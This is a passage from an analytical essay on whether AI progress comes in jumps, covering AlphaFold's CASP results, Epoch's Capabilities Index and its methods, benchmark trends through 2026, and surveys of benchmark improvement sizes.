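The estimate depends heavily on starting the trend in 2012. AlQuraishi describes the ten years before that as basically flat. If the best score was 40 in 2016 and no lower than the random level of 20 in 2006, it rose by at most 2 points a year. At that rate, AlphaFold's 18-point gain equals at least nine years of progress, which makes the jump at least seven years. Here, a kink in the trend shortly before the jump makes the jump look much smaller.

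AlphaFold also drew heavily on existing ideas. *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* (2019), by Hou, Wu and colleagues, whose own program came third, dates the first use of deep learning in the contest to 2012. Jinbo Xu's group had shown before the 2016 round that deep networks could greatly improve contact prediction. A few weeks before the 2018 results, Xu published a method that predicted the distance between two amino acids instead of just whether they touch.

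AlphaFold also predicted distances, but for each pair of amino acids it kept the whole range of possible distances and their probabilities. It combined these into a single measure of how well a shape fit the predictions, then adjusted the shape in small steps until the fit stopped improving. AlQuraishi credited about half of AlphaFold's gain to simple ideas like this one and half to excellent engineering of the network.

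AlQuraishi also thought that Xu's group and Yang Zhang's, which came second, together knew enough to build something that might have rivalled AlphaFold. Xu had the better distance predictions, and Zhang had the better program for turning predictions into shapes. But academic teams kept their methods secret until each round's results came out, so they could learn from each other only once every two years. He suspected that without DeepMind, someone would have combined the two advances in 2020. On this account, part of the 2018 jump came from advances that the field had already made but not yet combined.

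### AlphaFold 2 in 2020

AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 over all targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that three-quarters of the best predictions for the hardest targets scored at least 80. AlQuraishi reports in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that AlphaFold 2 had the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, whereas the first AlphaFold had been best for about a third.

The size of this jump depends mainly on how much weight the 2018 result gets in the trend. The table uses scores of 40 for 2016, 58 for 2018 and 85 for 2020. The pace before AlphaFold is set at 5 points a year, as implied by AlQuraishi's factor of 1.8. The last column uses the logarithm of the distance from a perfect score of 100, which is similar to using the logarithm of the error rate for ImageNet.

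| Trend before AlphaFold 2 | Predicted for 2020 (linear) | Size in years, linear | Size in years, logarithmic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012–2016 pace, ignoring 2018 | 60 | 5.0 | 15.3 |
| 2012–2016 pace, starting from the 2018 score | 68 | 3.4 | 12.3 |
| 2016–2018 pace | 76 | 1.0 | 3.8 |

If the first AlphaFold sets the trend, the second is only one year ahead of that trend on the linear scale. AI Impacts' rule for accepting a new pace supports using the last row, because the 2016 and 2018 rounds were two consecutive fast steps. The same rule would measure the 2018 result against the flat decade, since only one clearly fast step had come before it. That would make the first AlphaFold the larger jump on the linear scale, although no one in the field experienced it that way.

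The scores used to make the table are rough. At 5 points a year, the best score in 2012 would have been about 20, no better than a random prediction, so at least one of the inputs is probably inaccurate.

In 2018, AlQuraishi wrote that if progress continued at the pace the first AlphaFold had set, the average score on the hardest targets might reach about 85 in four years, though he saw no real reason to believe the trend would continue. AlphaFold 2 reached that score in two years.

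His personal expectations were further off. He says he had not expected most targets to score above 90 until the late 2020s, though he hadn't published that forecast. He thought the popular comparison with AlexNet undersold the result, and that AlphaFold 2 was more like reaching 2020's ImageNet accuracy in 2012. He noted that the next-best team was roughly where he had expected the whole field to be in 2022. The rest of the field had therefore done well too, and almost all of the surprise came from DeepMind's result.

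DeepMind had changed several things at once. Earlier programs summarized the related sequences in a table of which amino acids change together. AlphaFold 2 worked on the sequences themselves, using attention, as transformers do, to select which ones to draw on at each stage. DeepMind also trained the whole program on the accuracy of the final structure, instead of training one part to predict distances and leaving the folding to another. This may be why contact precision barely changed. AlQuraishi and another group had each built a program trained this way, but neither program could compete with the leading methods. AlQuraishi's account of AlphaFold 2 relies on a short talk by DeepMind and includes some guesswork.

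AlphaFold 2 scored 65 points higher than a random prediction would. About 25 of those points, or 38%, were beyond what the field would have gained by 2020 at its 2012–2016 pace. The comparable share was 27% for AlexNet, measured on raw error, and 20–25% for AlphaGo Zero. Of these cases, AlphaFold 2 counts most against Christiano's view of how much of a field's progress comes from jumps.

### Was the field mature?

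Christiano's claim is about crowded fields, so AlphaFold counts against it only if protein structure prediction was crowded.

Protein structure prediction was clearly a mature field by age. People had worked on the problem for decades, and CASP had given them a shared target since 1994 and the same score since its third round. In 2018, 98 research groups from 21 countries took part, about twice the number of institutions that the ImageNet contest had attracted by 2014. Probably few scientific benchmarks had had so many people working directly on them for so long.

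Protein structure prediction was not a mature field before AlphaFold if judged by spending. AlQuraishi estimated that the academic groups had only a few hundred researchers in total. Their laboratories had almost no professional software engineers and high turnover among students and junior researchers. Pharmaceutical companies had spent virtually nothing on general methods, although he thought they had far more reason to care about the problem than Google's parent company did. DeepMind's 2018 team had about ten people, but they worked together full-time with far better engineering support. AlphaFold 2 later trained on 128 of Google's specialised chips for several weeks, which was a lot by academic standards but not for a large technology company.

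Whether AlphaFold 2 counts against the gradual view depends on what makes a field mature. If easy gains run out with time, it is a serious counterexample. If they run out through money and coordinated effort, protein structure prediction was not yet mature, because it was poorly funded until a rich laboratory suddenly entered it, much as happened with Go. Christiano's own account of crowding favours the second reading, since it gives more weight to how much effort goes into a measure than to how long people have been trying.

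That reading is open to abuse, since after any jump someone can find a sense in which the field had been neglected. It isn't purely hindsight here, because AlQuraishi had complained about the lack of investment in 2018, two years before the larger surprise. But nobody had set a level of spending at which the field would count as crowded. The reading also has to account for the few hundred specialists who had not found in decades what a much smaller team found in about four years. That difference supports Yudkowsky's point that many people can work in a field without searching it very effectively.

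The lack of corporate spending is also relevant to Christiano's other claim, that valuable problems attract many people. AlQuraishi's 2018 post makes the drug companies look like an exception. By 2020 he was more cautious, explaining that better predictions would probably not change drug discovery in the short term because most of the cost of developing a drug comes long after anyone needs a protein's structure. If so, companies may have spent little because they expected to earn little, which would be consistent with Christiano's claim.

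### Single proteins level off

Progress on single proteins has nearly stopped since 2020, mostly because little room for improvement is left. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' latest overview, reports a small improvement in the 2022 round and almost none in 2024. For most proteins, the predictions already match the experimental structures about as closely as experimental error allows. The number of poor predictions is still falling, and *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (2025) found that the teams got the overall fold right for every target in the 2024 round.

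This saturation makes it hard to tell how large AlphaFold 2's lead was. Rivals passed the first AlphaFold with their own programs, which gave a rough measure of its lead. By 2024 most teams were building on some version of AlphaFold, so there is no independent line of progress to compare AlphaFold 2 with.

The next gains came in predicting protein complexes, in which several chains fit together. These predictions had improved only slightly in 2020, the year of AlphaFold 2. In 2022 the accuracy of predicted contacts between chains rose enormously, as teams adapted AlphaFold's methods to complexes. It rose again in 2024, but by less, and the targets may have been slightly easier. The typical score is now about 0.8 out of 1, which probably leaves room for improvement. AlQuraishi had predicted in 2020 that moving from single proteins to complexes would be easier than what DeepMind had just done.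 Anyone who followed AlphaFold 2 could have expected the leap in 2022, even though it wasn't foreseeable from earlier scores for complexes.

AlphaFold 3, released during the 2024 round, was only modestly better than AlphaFold 2 at predicting protein structures, but did much better at predicting how small drug-like molecules attach to proteins. The organisers ran it for comparison on sets of such molecules from two drug companies, and it comfortably beat every team that had entered. These cases were fairly easy because the proteins were well-known drug targets and biologists had already published structures of some of them with molecules attached.

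Nothing similar has happened yet for RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA. The 2024 round had 42 RNA targets, and the best deep-learning methods did no better on them than older approaches. Both did very badly when there was no related structure to copy, and the scores were no better than in 2022. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the reason is probably that biologists have solved far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, which leaves the networks little to train on, though RNA may instead be a harder problem.

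## General-purpose models since 2024, read as one field and as several

Unlike the entries in the protein contest, which all had the same task, a general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude is trained to write programs, solve mathematics problems, read charts and look for security flaws. We can therefore treat work on the same models as one field or as several. By 2024 this work was among the most crowded parts of machine learning, so it comes closer than Go or protein folding to the conditions in Christiano's claim.

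### How Epoch puts different benchmarks on one scale

No single benchmark covers the whole period. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a test that separated the models of 2023 usually can't separate those of 2026. Epoch's Capabilities Index gets around this by combining many benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which assumes that every model has one overall capability, C, and that every benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

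**score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))**

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise as models get better. Fitting finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that most closely reproduce the measured scores.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old model was tested only on an easy benchmark, a new model only on a hard one, and a third model on both. The third model's two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, which lets us compare the other two models. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and excluded any model with three scores or fewer.

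Epoch calculates the index without using release dates or training compute, so nothing in the method forces it to rise in a straight line. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150, and scales every other score to those two.

The same gain on the index can produce very different gains on different benchmarks. Suppose the index rises by 15 points in a year and a benchmark starts the year at 10%. The benchmark score reaches 19% if its slope is 0.05 per index point, and 69% if its slope is 0.2. A steep benchmark can therefore appear to jump while the index climbs steadily, much as a benchmark with all-or-nothing scoring can.

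*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that the assumption of a single capability is false, but the assumption works fairly well. The fitted scores closely match the real ones on most benchmarks with plenty of data. Some of the misses follow a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks, and the collection leans toward mathematics and reasoning. If Epoch split one benchmark in half and entered both halves, the index would count that benchmark twice.

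### From GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2

| Released | Model with the highest score | Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
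| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 169 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

The scores up to June 2026 come from one edition of Epoch AI's index, which also lists other record-holders between these dates. The last two scores come from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, after Epoch changed its statistical method. Scores differ by a point or more between editions because Epoch recalculates all of them as new results arrive.

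Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 held the record for roughly a year, and that the next longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. To find the break, Epoch took the 17 models that had set a record between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted a line with one bend in it:

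**index = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)**

Here t is the date and T is the date of the bend. The slope is b before T and b + c after it. Epoch tried 5,000 possible dates for T and kept the one whose line passed closest to the 17 scores. It then repeated the procedure on resampled data to see how much the result varied.

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Points a year before the bend | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
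| Points a year after the bend | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85-fold | 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The slopes in the table give a speed-up of 85%, slightly below the headline figure. A bent line scored better than a straight one in 80 to 90% of the resampled datasets, even on statistical tests that penalise its extra flexibility.

That is moderately good evidence of a change but weak evidence about its date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested a similar method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and the method falsely detected a speed-up 38% of the time on average. On the real scores, it found a 1.95-fold speed-up, just short of its twofold threshold for detection. The paper also cautions that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single bend.

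The earlier rate of 8.3 points a year is also uncertain. It averages over fast and slow stretches. In the edition that Epoch used for the fit, the record rose by 7 points in the year before GPT-4 and by about 1.5 points in the thirteen months after it. GPT-4's score also has a 90% interval 18 points wide.

Later models provide a better check because they were not used in the fit. GPT-5 is fixed at 150 in every edition, so we can extend the line from there. At 15.5 points a year, the line predicts 163.0 for June 2026 and 166.6 for early September. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 at the time of Lee's analysis by subject, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Both scores are close to the predictions, which indicates that the faster pace had lasted.

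Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is 4.6 points above the 169.4 that the same line predicts for 9 November, or three and a half months ahead of the trend. Using Epoch's more recent estimate of the pace since September 2024, 14 points a year, the lead is five and a half months. Bogaart and colleagues call the result notable but only one data point. It could be a small jump or the start of another kink, and it will take scores from later models to tell which.

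The method may also explain part of it. Astra's score went from 166 in Lee's analysis to 169 in November, and three points equals two or three months of progress. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents the new method as giving better-justified margins of error, and Epoch says it moved the stronger models by only about one point on average. But Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects to its handling of perfect scores. The index's curve approaches 100% without reaching it, so a perfect score has to be treated as some value below 100%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, a score of 99% puts a model 23 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% puts it 35 points above. Results on other benchmarks will pull the estimate back, but the problem gets worse as more benchmarks saturate.

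Fable 5.2 also ranked first on a second composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, it scored 65 and passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. This result supports the model's rank but doesn't confirm how far it is above the trend.

### Did reasoning models bring a jump or a kink?

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024, and the full o1 in December. These models reason at length before answering, which is the obvious explanation for faster progress.

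From o1-mini to o1, the index rose by 6.0 points in a little over three months. At 15 points a year, that rise would take about five months, so o1 was less than two months ahead of that pace. A fairer measure would include the arrival of o1-mini itself and compare against the pace before the bend.

| Step | Points gained | Months taken | Jump at 15 points a year | Jump at 8.3 points a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
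| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini | 6.6 | 2.8 | 3 months | 7 months |
| o1-mini to o1 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 2 months | 6 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 4 months | 12 months |

Even if we treat everything from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 as one event, the jump equals only about a year of progress, or 19 months at the 6 points a year that Epoch gives for models without reasoning. Both figures are well short of the three or four years that would be striking on a young benchmark.

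We can't use Epoch's bent line to tell whether there was a jump, because its two halves have to meet. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) removed that restriction. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures, using only the data up to a certain date, and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. The measures were the Capabilities Index, the length of tasks that models can complete, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

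On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The reasoning line started higher and was two to three times as steep, so reasoning models brought both a jump and faster progress afterwards.

The change in pace has mattered more than the initial jump. When o1-mini came out, it scored 4 to 7 points above the best models without reasoning. The difference between gaining 14 and 6 points a year adds another 17 points by November 2026. A forecaster who had extended the old pace of 8.3 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo would have expected a score of about 149 by then, which is a little below GPT-5's score and 25 points too low.

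WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on working under such limits. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Companies can therefore train models on such problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The speed-up may have been smaller for work that is harder to check.

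The dates don't fit reasoning models perfectly either, since April 2024 is five months before o1-mini. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* makes the same objection about the task-length series, where the faster trend seems to begin in February or March 2024 and includes several models without reasoning.

The index supports that objection. Among models without reasoning, the best score rose by 1.4 points in the thirteen months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo (1.3 points a year), then by 10 points in the ten and a half months to GPT-4.5 (about 11 points a year). Choosing the dividing point after seeing the scores exaggerates the contrast, and GPT-4's score may be too high. But Epoch's average of 6 points a year for these models hides a good deal of acceleration, and reasoning can't be the whole cause. Epoch notes that companies made several changes in the same few months,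 including heavier use of reinforcement learning.

OpenAI has since published the loss of its models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the results as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size. Pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3.

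Over those three years, the index rose by 27 points. Loss was the measure on which gradualists had the best record in 2021, yet it would have shown no progress during a period when progress was rapid. The loss figures are open to doubt because OpenAI used little held-out text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces. Yudkowsky responded to the figures by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, the same complaint Gwern made about GPT-3.

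### Mathematics

Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score when Tier 4 launched in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

The two scores come from different sets of problems. The launch set had 50. In June 2026 Epoch released a revised set of 43, after an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Correct answers to faulty problems can be marked wrong, so part of the rise may come from more accurate marking.

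Scores on the revised set alone still rose very fast. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* lists 20% for GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI's leading model of October 2025, and 100% as the best score to date. Scores rose from 20% to 97.6% in eleven months.

The scores of GPT-5 Pro and Astra don't require a jump in mathematical ability. The index rose by 16 to 19 points between the two models, and on a benchmark with a slope of 0.3, a 17-point gain is enough to raise a score from 20% to about 98%. That slope was chosen to fit the scores, so the calculation can't prove that progress was smooth.

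The index would not have predicted Tier 4 scores well, though. Claude Opus 4.5 came out seven weeks after GPT-5 Pro and is within a point or so of it on the index, yet it scored 5% on the revised set, a quarter of GPT-5 Pro's score.

Epoch also calculates the index for individual subjects, and Lee's analysis of Astra shows how far one model's scores can differ between them. Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 164 overall but was ahead of Astra in software engineering, with 167. If the subject scales are comparable, the 6-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores equals about five months of progress at the recent pace. Dividing the field changes Astra's position relative to its rivals, but in this case doesn't reveal a lead of several years.

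In early 2022, Christiano and Yudkowsky gave competing odds on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. The prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes Christiano's final figures as 8% for a gold medal and 4% for solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of a gold medal above 16%.

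In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, so Yudkowsky won. Because he had given this outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano had, it should double the odds we give his view relative to Christiano's on this question. They had agreed to treat it as one bit of evidence, which is equivalent to a factor of two.

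A bit is not much, and Christiano had said from the start that a single event he gave about a 10% chance shouldn't count heavily against him. A comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* also noted that the AI would have four contests to win. The medal shows that mathematical ability improved faster than Christiano expected, but not that it jumped, since fast, steady progress would produce the same result.

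Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little new ability. The five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything they had managed. With slightly different problems, the same models might have missed gold or won it comfortably. Because a medal threshold can turn a small difference in ability into a yes or a no, it is a poor way to measure a jump.

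### Puzzles

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in which a player has to work out the rules by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, says in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people can solve all of the puzzles, while the best model scored 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, according to the foundation's results. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

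Those later results depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles and manages its notes. The foundation treats the 62.7%, from its standard harness, as the like-for-like figure. With a second harness that used features designed by OpenAI, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day. Changing the harness added more points than the field had gained since July.

Assuming four months passed between the release and Opus 5's result, the score rose by 7.4 percentage points a month. At that rate, it would have reached 40% by early September. Astra scored 22.6 points higher than that, a jump equal to about three months of progress at the earlier rate.

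Because the score starts near zero and can't exceed 100%, a straight line fits its log-odds more naturally than the score itself. The log-odds are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction, and the index's curve is a straight line on this scale. The log-odds rose from −5.29 in March to −0.84 in July, or 1.11 a month. Extending that trend to September predicts log-odds of 0.66, which is a score of 66%. Astra was slightly below the trend.

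Neither calculation deserves much weight, because each trend has only two points and the first point is unreliable. An earlier version of the foundation's paper gave the best score at release as 0.37%. This is so close to zero that the small difference between the two versions' figures equals more than a week of progress on the second scale.

The difficulty applies to nearly every new benchmark. People build new benchmarks because models have saturated the old ones, and they choose tasks that current models fail. The first scores are therefore close to zero, where even large improvements in the models hardly change them, and there is no earlier rate of progress to compare a jump with.

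Running older models on the new test wouldn't help much. If every model from 2023 to 2025 scores zero, the old rate of progress is also zero, and the size-in-years formula doesn't work. In such cases, AI Impacts looked for a jump in some broader measure. Astra's first score on the Capabilities Index was within a point of the trend, so by that measure its rise on ARC-AGI-3 wasn't part of a general jump. However, the index could easily miss an ability that few of its benchmarks require.

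### Cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well they carry out tasks such as breaking into a simulated network. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which it published in May 2026, reports that two models "substantially exceeded both" of the institute's trends. One was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. The finding is harder to dismiss because the institute had earlier results to compare new models with.

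Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about language models, describes Mythos as close to trend on Epoch's index. A rough check supports him. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists Mythos at 159.2 on Anthropic's own version of the index, and extending Epoch's trend from GPT-5 gives between 159 and 160 for April 2026. Anthropic's version may not use quite the same benchmarks or scale, so the agreement could be partly luck. Still, Mythos would need a score in the 170s to be a year ahead of the trend.

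Both claims can be true. Attacking computer systems is a small part of what the index measures, so a model can be far ahead of its predecessors at that and ordinary on average. Marcus's point counts against treating Mythos as a general leap, but it doesn't show that the Institute was wrong about cyber tasks. The trend in cyber tasks matters more to anyone responsible for defending a network.

Some evidence also comes from outside the benchmarks. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. The count reflects how hard companies search as well as how well they can search, and companies that hear about a powerful new tool will search harder. They may also have been clearing a backlog. Still, this is one of the few cases in which a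 measure that predates the new models, as ARC-AGI-3 does not, changed abruptly after they arrived.

The Institute's result is a better example than FrontierMath or ARC-AGI-3 of a subfield jumping when the whole field doesn't, because the trend was established before the change. But two models released close together aren't enough to tell whether the change is a jump or a kink in the trend.

### The length of tasks

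METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do without supervision, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Globaia's summary, this length rose from two seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026.

The result in hours is easier to understand than an index score, and the logarithm of the task length has followed a long, fairly regular trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the index predicted this logarithm well. Both series also show progress speeding up in 2024, although Epoch dates the change in METR's series to October and estimates it at 40%. The two series are not fully independent, since both rely heavily on programming.

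In the version of METR's data that Epoch used, GPT-4 managed tasks of 5.4 minutes in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo managed 6.6 minutes in April 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which isn't a reasoning model, reached 18.7 minutes two months later. An updated version reached 29.6 minutes in October 2024, compared with 22.2 minutes for the reasoning model o1-preview. As on the index, some of the speed-up came before reasoning models or without them.

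We can't tell from this series whether the models of 2026 jumped, because they have reached the end of METR's scale. A model's 50% point is easy to locate when the model passes most of the short tasks and fails most of the long ones. Once the model passes nearly everything, the 50% point lies among the few longest tasks or beyond them, and the estimate depends on the shape of the curve METR assumes. A model capable of 20-hour tasks and one capable of 200-hour tasks might then look much the same. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

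The estimates were already imprecise below that limit. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has an estimate of 289 minutes in the same data, with an interval from 109 to 1,225. The upper end is more than eleven times the lower, or three and a half doublings. If task length doubles every four months, the uncertainty in that one result covers 14 months of progress. By most of the estimates above, that is more than the whole jump when reasoning models arrived.

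On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment based partly on access to Anthropic. According to Globaia, METR concluded that progress at the company had about doubled. The evidence included Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index, with scores for unreleased models, and METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. If METR is right, a new kink began inside one company before it could appear in the public record, and a single release might later make it look like a jump there.

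## How often jumps occur across many benchmarks

AlexNet, AlphaGo and AlphaFold became famous because they did much better than people expected, so a list of such cases can't show how common jumps are. To estimate that, we need surveys that also include benchmarks few people remember. Three of the main surveys use Papers With Code, a website that collected published results on thousands of benchmarks.

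### Growth, stagnation and late bursts

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, started with 3,765 benchmarks, 2,447 in computer vision and 1,318 in language processing. They tracked how the best scores changed over time, using only records with at least five entries spread over at least a year. This left 1,079 score histories from 654 benchmarks, since some benchmarks are scored in more than one way.

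| Pattern | Curves | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

Ott and colleagues stretched every curve to the same length and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. They then grouped the curves with a self-organising map, a neural network that places similar shapes near each other. A benchmark that went from 90.0% to 90.4% can therefore have the same shape as one that went from 30% to 90%. The 22% is the share of curves that rose mostly at the end, however small the rise. Curves in the first group can contain jumps too. Ott and colleagues use ImageNet as their example of continuous growth, even though the contest's scores jumped in 2012.

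Some of the late bursts may come from neglect. Each curve stays at the best score until somebody publishes a better one. If researchers ignore a benchmark for three years and then try a current method on it, the curve is flat for three years and then jumps, even if methods improved steadily in between. Neglect was common, since nearly half of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from fewer than three dates. A benchmark that researchers abandoned also has the same flat curve as one on which they got stuck.

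Missing results can also make steady progress look like a jump. Ott and colleagues checked 365 papers and estimated that the website Papers With Code listed only about a third of all record-setting results. Their sample contained just 14 such results, so the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to two-thirds.

They pooled vision and language when they grouped the curves, but drew a separate timeline of gains for each. The timelines show each gain as a share of the benchmark's total improvement from its first result to its latest. If a score goes from 60 to 62, then 70, then 72, the step from 62 to 70 is 8 of the 12 points, or 67%. In language processing, most gains were modest until 2018, and the large ones clustered slightly in 2018 and 2019, soon after the transformer appeared. Vision had no common pattern. Image classification improved continuously from 2013, while notable advances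 began in 2016 in 3D vision and in 2017 in image generation.

Ott and colleagues arranged 947 tasks into a hierarchy by hand. For instance, "semantic analysis" includes judging whether two texts mean similar things and working out which sense of a word a writer intended. For each task and month, the timelines show only the largest gain on any benchmark. A task with twenty benchmarks therefore has more chances to show a large gain than a task with one. Grouping benchmarks broadly makes jumps more visible in these timelines, though it would hide them if the gains were averaged.

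The survey concludes that progress on specific tasks is rather unpredictable and prone to unexpected bursts. The curves support the idea that progress is often uneven, but they can't show how often large jumps occur.

### A power law for the size of improvements

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, modelled the size of each improvement directly. They began with speedrunning, in which people compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, because it has much longer series of improvements. Their 25 speedrunning categories had 1,731 world records between them, while no machine-learning benchmark in their data had more than 13 improvements.

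In both cases, improvements tended to shrink as they accumulated. For machine learning, they fitted

**ln(gain) = a + b × ln(n) + noise**

Here n is 1 for the first improvement on a benchmark, 2 for the next, and so on. The gain is the fall in the log-odds of the error rate p, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Without the noise, the gain follows a power law, proportional to n^b. Each benchmark has its own value of a, but these values are assumed to cluster around a common average. Data from other benchmarks can therefore help estimate a for a benchmark with only three improvements.

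On average, a was −1.545 and b was −0.573. The table below shows the typical gains these values imply, and its last column shows how each gain would change an error rate of 20%.

| Improvement | Typical fall in log-odds | A 20% error rate becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 0.213 | 16.8% |
| 4th | 0.096 | 18.5% |
| 10th | 0.057 | 19.1% |

The noise around these values has a standard deviation of about 1.08, so roughly two-thirds of individual improvements are between a third and three times the typical size.

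To test the model, Erdil and Sevilla held back the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted its size. The average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no improvement. That forecast is easy to beat, because every held-back result was an improvement. A version of the model in which gains shrink exponentially did nearly as well, at 10.8%, so the data can't show whether a power law is the right curve.

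On speedrunning, the model's average error was 23% lower than that of a forecast of no improvement. The advantage fell to about 4% with squared errors, which give the largest errors much more weight. A few very large improvements dominated the squared errors, and none of the models predicted them well. So the model may be useful for estimating how often large gains occur, but it is of very little use for predicting when they will occur.

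Erdil and Sevilla also concluded that machine-learning benchmarks were far from saturated, which seems to contradict the 35% in the earlier table. Their reason was that gains shrank more slowly than in speedrunning. The tenth improvement on a benchmark was typically 27% as large as the first, compared with 12% in the speedrunning model. But a benchmark adds nothing to their data once its results stop improving, whereas Ott and colleagues count its flat years. Ott and colleagues also measured each curve against the best score anyone had reached, which may be well below the highest possible score.

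### About one improvement in fifty

The main result of Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* is that about one in fifty improvements is ten times the size of recent ones. This is the closest thing we have to a base rate for jumps in machine-learning benchmarks.

Erdil and Sevilla rounded the standard deviation of the noise to 1. An improvement two standard deviations above the typical one is then e², or 7.4, times as large, and a normal distribution exceeds that level about 2% of the time. Roughly 2% of the actual forecasts were also off by that factor. The "ten times" figure generously rounds up 7.4. With their fitted standard deviation of 1.08, the chance of a full tenfold gain is about one in 60.

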